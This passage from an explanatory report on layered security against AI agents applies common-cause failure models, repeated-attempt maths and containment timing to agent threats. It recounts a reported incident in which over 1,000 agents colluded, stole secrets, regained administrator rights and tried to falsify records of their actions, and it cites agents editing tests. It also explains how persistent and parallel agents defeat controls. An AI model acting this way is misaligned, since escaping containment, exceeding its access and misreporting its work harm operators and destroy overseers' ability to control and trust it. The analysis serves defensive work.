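or 0.1 percent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule for any number of layers, which is to multiply their miss rates, provided they fail independently. With ten layers like these, as in an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the probability falls to one in ten billion. Real defences don't come close to that, because one event can defeat several layers at once.

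### When one event defeats every layer

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the example, the cause might be a stolen administrator password that opens all three layers. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, as perhaps the most common way to calculate the effect.

The model splits each layer's failures into two parts. Q is the probability that a layer fails, and β is the share of its failures that come from the common cause. For n layers,

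probability that all fail = ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ + βQ

If three layers each fail with probability 0.1, and a fifth of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, all three fail together with probability (0.8 × 0.1)³ + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0205, or about 2 percent. The first term covers the cases where every layer fails separately, and the second covers the shared cause. The total is about twenty times the 0.1 percent expected if the layers failed independently.

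The table gives the probability that every layer fails, when each one alone fails 10 percent of the time.

| Share of failures from the common cause (β) | Two layers | Three layers | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.59% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2.64% | 2.05% | 2% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.01% | 5% |

Extra layers soon stop helping much, because the second term of the formula doesn't depend on how many there are. With β at 20 percent, going from three layers to ten lowers the joint failure rate only from 2.05 to 2 percent. With three layers, halving β would lower it to 1.07 percent. A company with several controls may therefore gain more from giving them separate administrators than from buying another product.

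The formula assumes that the common cause always defeats every layer and that the layers are equally reliable. A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says power plants have mostly replaced it with models in which a common cause can defeat some components without defeating all of them. For example, if half of each layer's shared failures affected just one other layer, the joint rate for three layers would be about 1.2 percent instead of 2.05. The NRC still considers the simpler model useful when data are scarce, as they are for AI agents. For layers with different failure rates, Rausand and Lundteigen describe using the geometric mean of the rates, but warn that the result may be unrealistic if the rates differ greatly.

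The model was also built for equipment, such as pumps, that fails by accident. An agent may deliberately look for a fault that defeats several controls at once, so a β based on accidental failures is likely to be too low.

### How independent are real layers?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures among five checks that decide whether an agent may carry out an action. One was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Yang tested every check on the same 560 actions, all of which should have been blocked, and so could count how often two checks missed the same action.

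| Pair | Missed separately | Predicted joint misses if independent | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Fitting the beta-factor formula to the two judges gives a β of about 46 percent. Yang estimates that 32 to 62 percent of the excess overlap, depending on the method, arises because some actions are hard to judge. The β therefore doesn't mean that the judges share a faulty component. Choosing judges from different vendors gave no clear advantage.

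Improving a single layer's score did not always improve the whole defence. Adding rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

The good result for rules combined with a judge is tentative, because no attacker was adapting to the checks and there were too few data to establish that the rules and the judge fail independently. On one unfamiliar set of actions, the rules missed 53 percent. A layer that misses half of all attacks only halves the number that get through, even if it fails independently of the other layers.

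Relying on one AI model for several security jobs creates a similar problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of a program from the same specification. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, but many of the programs failed in the same ways. A company that uses one model to configure its firewall, monitor it and test it should therefore not multiply the three failure rates.

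### Finding shared causes

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that root cause. If someone steals a password that opens three controls, the theft is the root cause and the shared password is the coupling factor. A defender can't prevent every theft but can give each control a different password. The coupling factors they list for industrial equipment include shared software, staff, procedures and location. The next table lists coupling factors for security controls.

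| What the controls share | What could go wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A credential | A thief gets through every control that accepts it | Revoke it on a staging copy and see what stops working |
| An administrator | One stolen account can switch off all the controls | List every control that each administrator can change |
| A vendor or model | One flaw or blind spot affects several products | Give each product the same cases and count the joint misses |
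| A log store | An intruder who disables it silences every alert that depends on it | Disconnect it on a staging copy and see which alerts still fire |
| A service that can change its own network limits | An agent that takes over the service can open a way out | Log in as the service and try to change a harmless rule |

OpenAI's network had at least two of these problems on 19 July. OpenAI says agents read 956 secrets from a store that held keys to the package service and credentials for its monitoring tool's sensors. This one theft put both prevention and detection at risk, although OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials to interfere with monitoring. Agents also used stolen cloud credentials to create public entry points that may have exposed part of the internal network. OpenAI is now adding controls meant to stop services from changing their own network boundaries.

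Engineers distinguish common-cause failures from cascading failures, in which one component's failure makes the next one fail. Agents cause many cascades, since getting past one control often yields a credential for another. The beta-factor model doesn't account for cascades, so the defender should look for them in the access graph.

β is hard to estimate. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a 1987 checklist by Humphreys that gives values of up to 30 percent and puts the most weight on operating procedures. The checklist in IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, gives 1 to 10 percent for sensors, and critics consider its scores somewhat arbitrary. Neither checklist was designed for computer security. A defender can instead try several values, such as the 5, 20 and 50 percent in the table above, and see whether the decision changes.

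Attacking all the layers together is better still, because the results include any dependence between them. A tester who sees no joint failure in 149 independent attempts can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 2 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 attempts. Someone who claims a joint failure rate as low as 0.1 percent has therefore probably assumed that the layers fail independently instead of measuring the rate.

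### What repeated attempts do

Even a very low failure rate is dangerous if an agent can keep trying. The probability of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

where p is the probability for each attempt. A 0.1 percent chance becomes about 63 percent over 1,000 attempts. At that rate, the agent needs 693 attempts to have an even chance of getting through. With the 2.05 percent rate from the common-cause example, it needs only 34.

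The formula exaggerates the danger for fixed rules, where a 10 percent failure rate may mean that one rule in ten is faulty. But agents that learn from their failures can do much better than the formula predicts. If exactly one of 1,000 possible approaches works, an agent that picks approaches at random and forgets its failures has a 63 percent chance of finding it in 1,000 attempts. An agent that never repeats a failed approach is certain to find it in that many attempts, and 100 agents that share a list of failed approaches need at most ten attempts each.

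An agent that gets past one layer can also keep that access while it works on the next. Suppose three independent layers each fail 10 percent of the time. If an agent must get past all three in a single attempt, it needs 1,000 attempts on average. If it can keep its access after each layer, it needs about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in all. Multiplying the failure rates therefore greatly overstates the protection from layers that an agent meets one after another, unless something removes its access in between.

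The agents in the July attack shared failures as well as successes. Wijk and colleagues found that some of them ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator rights. Runs are independent tests only if the defender removes such material and replaces any credentials the agents have seen.

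### When a delay is enough

A control that an agent eventually gets around can still prevent the damage if it gives responders enough time. This happens when

attack time without the control + delay > time to detection + time from detection to containment

with both sides measured from the first unauthorised action. Suppose an attack takes 20 minutes, an alert fires after 10, and staff need another 40 to cut off the agent. Containment then comes at 50 minutes. A control that adds 25 minutes is no use, since the attack is over at 45, but one that adds 35 minutes saves the data. If an automatic system could cut off the agent five minutes after the alert, the defender would need no delay at all.

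Response times vary, so it is better to use their full distribution than an average. If staff contain 10 percent of intrusions within 20 minutes and 60 percent within an hour, delaying a 20-minute attack by 40 minutes raises the chance of stopping it from 10 to 60 percent. Adding a response that works 60 percent of the time to the three layers that fail together 2.05 percent of the time would reduce the combined failure rate to about 0.8 percent. This calculation doesn't hold if whatever makes the three layers fail together also blocks the alert to staff.

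In OpenAI's timeline for 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to assess the activity before pausing it. If the alert had started this process, the pause would have come by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

Delays shrink when many agents attack at once. If one agent takes ten hours on average to find a way around a control, and is equally likely to find it at any moment, the first of 100 independent agents will find it after an average of six minutes. A test with one attacker can therefore greatly overstate the delay a control would impose on many. Decoys may be more useful here. SANS argues that they slow an autonomous attacker while giving defenders clear evidence of an intrusion.

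### Will layered controls be enough?

OpenAI concludes from the incident that every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls for prevention, detection and mitigation. It says that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication are still vital, but that defenders should expect agents to find unknown flaws and attack the controls themselves. The SANS Internet Storm Center also recommends familiar measures. The intrusion provides some support for this advice, because the agents made much of their progress with stolen credentials, some of which were shared or gave too much access, while an agent with a narrower credential failed to get wider cluster listings or stored secrets. However, nobody has published a rerun of the attack with the missing controls in place.

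Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators from METR, doubts that stronger security will be enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls focusing solely on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will try their hardest to find holes. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) says the evidence went far beyond what the investigators expected. Cotra had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, but more than 1,000 had worked together, and some had tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating involved a single agent editing a test or finding an answer file.

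Cotra's forecast that agents will soon be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company is a personal judgement. But GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in every attempt, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, which supports the expectation of rapid progress. Nobody was defending the range, so the result shows how quickly preventive controls can lose their value, but it doesn't show that a complete defence would fail.

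Two other objections concern attacks that may bypass the layers or go undetected. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. More barriers around a sandbox also can't prevent the authority failure that Bhushan describes, in which an agent misuses access it already has.

The two sides disagree less than the quotations suggest. Cotra objects to relying on security alone, and OpenAI's plan also includes training models to behave better and monitoring their reasoning. Cotra would prefer to make models less inclined to cheat and to have rules that apply to every AI company, but only AI companies and governments can do those things. A shop or a hospital can't make a criminal's agent less inclined to attack, so layered controls remain its main defence. For such organisations,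 Cotra's argument is mostly a reason to retest those controls whenever agents improve.

Readers of Cotra's essay also asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on machines with no internet connection. It is a good question, because an attacker can't use a connection that doesn't exist. OpenAI had kept the package service because some tasks needed software from it. After the attack, the company removed the service from that environment. Siddik notes that researchers have mostly studied controls individually and much less in combination, so there is still no measured joint failure rate that could settle the dispute.

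### Deciding whether to deploy an agent

A deployment decision should be based on the pessimistic end of the estimate. Suppose the shop from the purple-team exercise has attacked its repaired support agent in ten independent runs, none of which stole a customer's record. The true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. If the shop expects ten determined attacks a year, it should plan for two or three thefts. That may be acceptable if each theft exposes one customer's orders, but not if it exposes the whole database. With 59 runs and no thefts, the upper limit would fall to 5 percent, or about one theft every two years at the same rate of attack.

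The table sets out what the shop knows and what would change its decision.

| Control | Evidence held | Gap | Grounds for restricting the agent | Evidence expires when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on which customers the key can read | No theft in ten runs | The theft rate could still be 26% | Any run obtains another customer's record | A stronger model appears or the key's permissions change |
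| Egress rule | It refused every direct connection | Data can leave through the ticketing system | The agent needs access to more sensitive data | Someone adds a destination or gives the agent a new tool |
| Alert for customer data | A test alert reached the engineer on call | Nobody has timed an unannounced response | The response takes longer than the attack | The staff rota, alert settings or log store changes |
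| Boundary around the payment system | None | No run has reached it | The missing test is enough | Someone changes the network, once a test has provided evidence |
| Independence of the controls | The database and firewall use different credentials | One administrator can change both | An agent could obtain that administrator's credentials | The company merges accounts or moves controls to one vendor |

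On this evidence, the shop could reasonably let the agent look up orders and draft replies. An employee should approve each reply, at least until the shop has done more runs, and the agent should be kept away from any machine connected to the payment system. OpenAI took a similar approach after July. It decided separately for each type of work whether to let a model resume, with monitoring, review, and restrictions on the model's environment, network access and prompts. Even lower-risk cyber tests did not restart automatically.

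The expiry column matters because evidence can become outdated even if the company changes nothing. When Yang requested one version of a judging model, the provider supplied another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had answered each call. A company that uses a hosted model as a control should log that field and repeat its tests when the version changes. Attackers' models also improve, so a major model release is a reason to test again even if the defence is the same.

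A failure in one control should also reduce confidence in the others. When a deficiency causes one component to fail, NRC analysts adjust the estimated risk of a common-cause failure for all the components that could share the deficiency. In the three-layer example with β at 20 percent, learning that one layer has failed raises the probability that each of the other two has failed from 10 to 26 percent. If the shop finds that someone has misconfigured its egress rule, it should immediately retest everything else that person configured.
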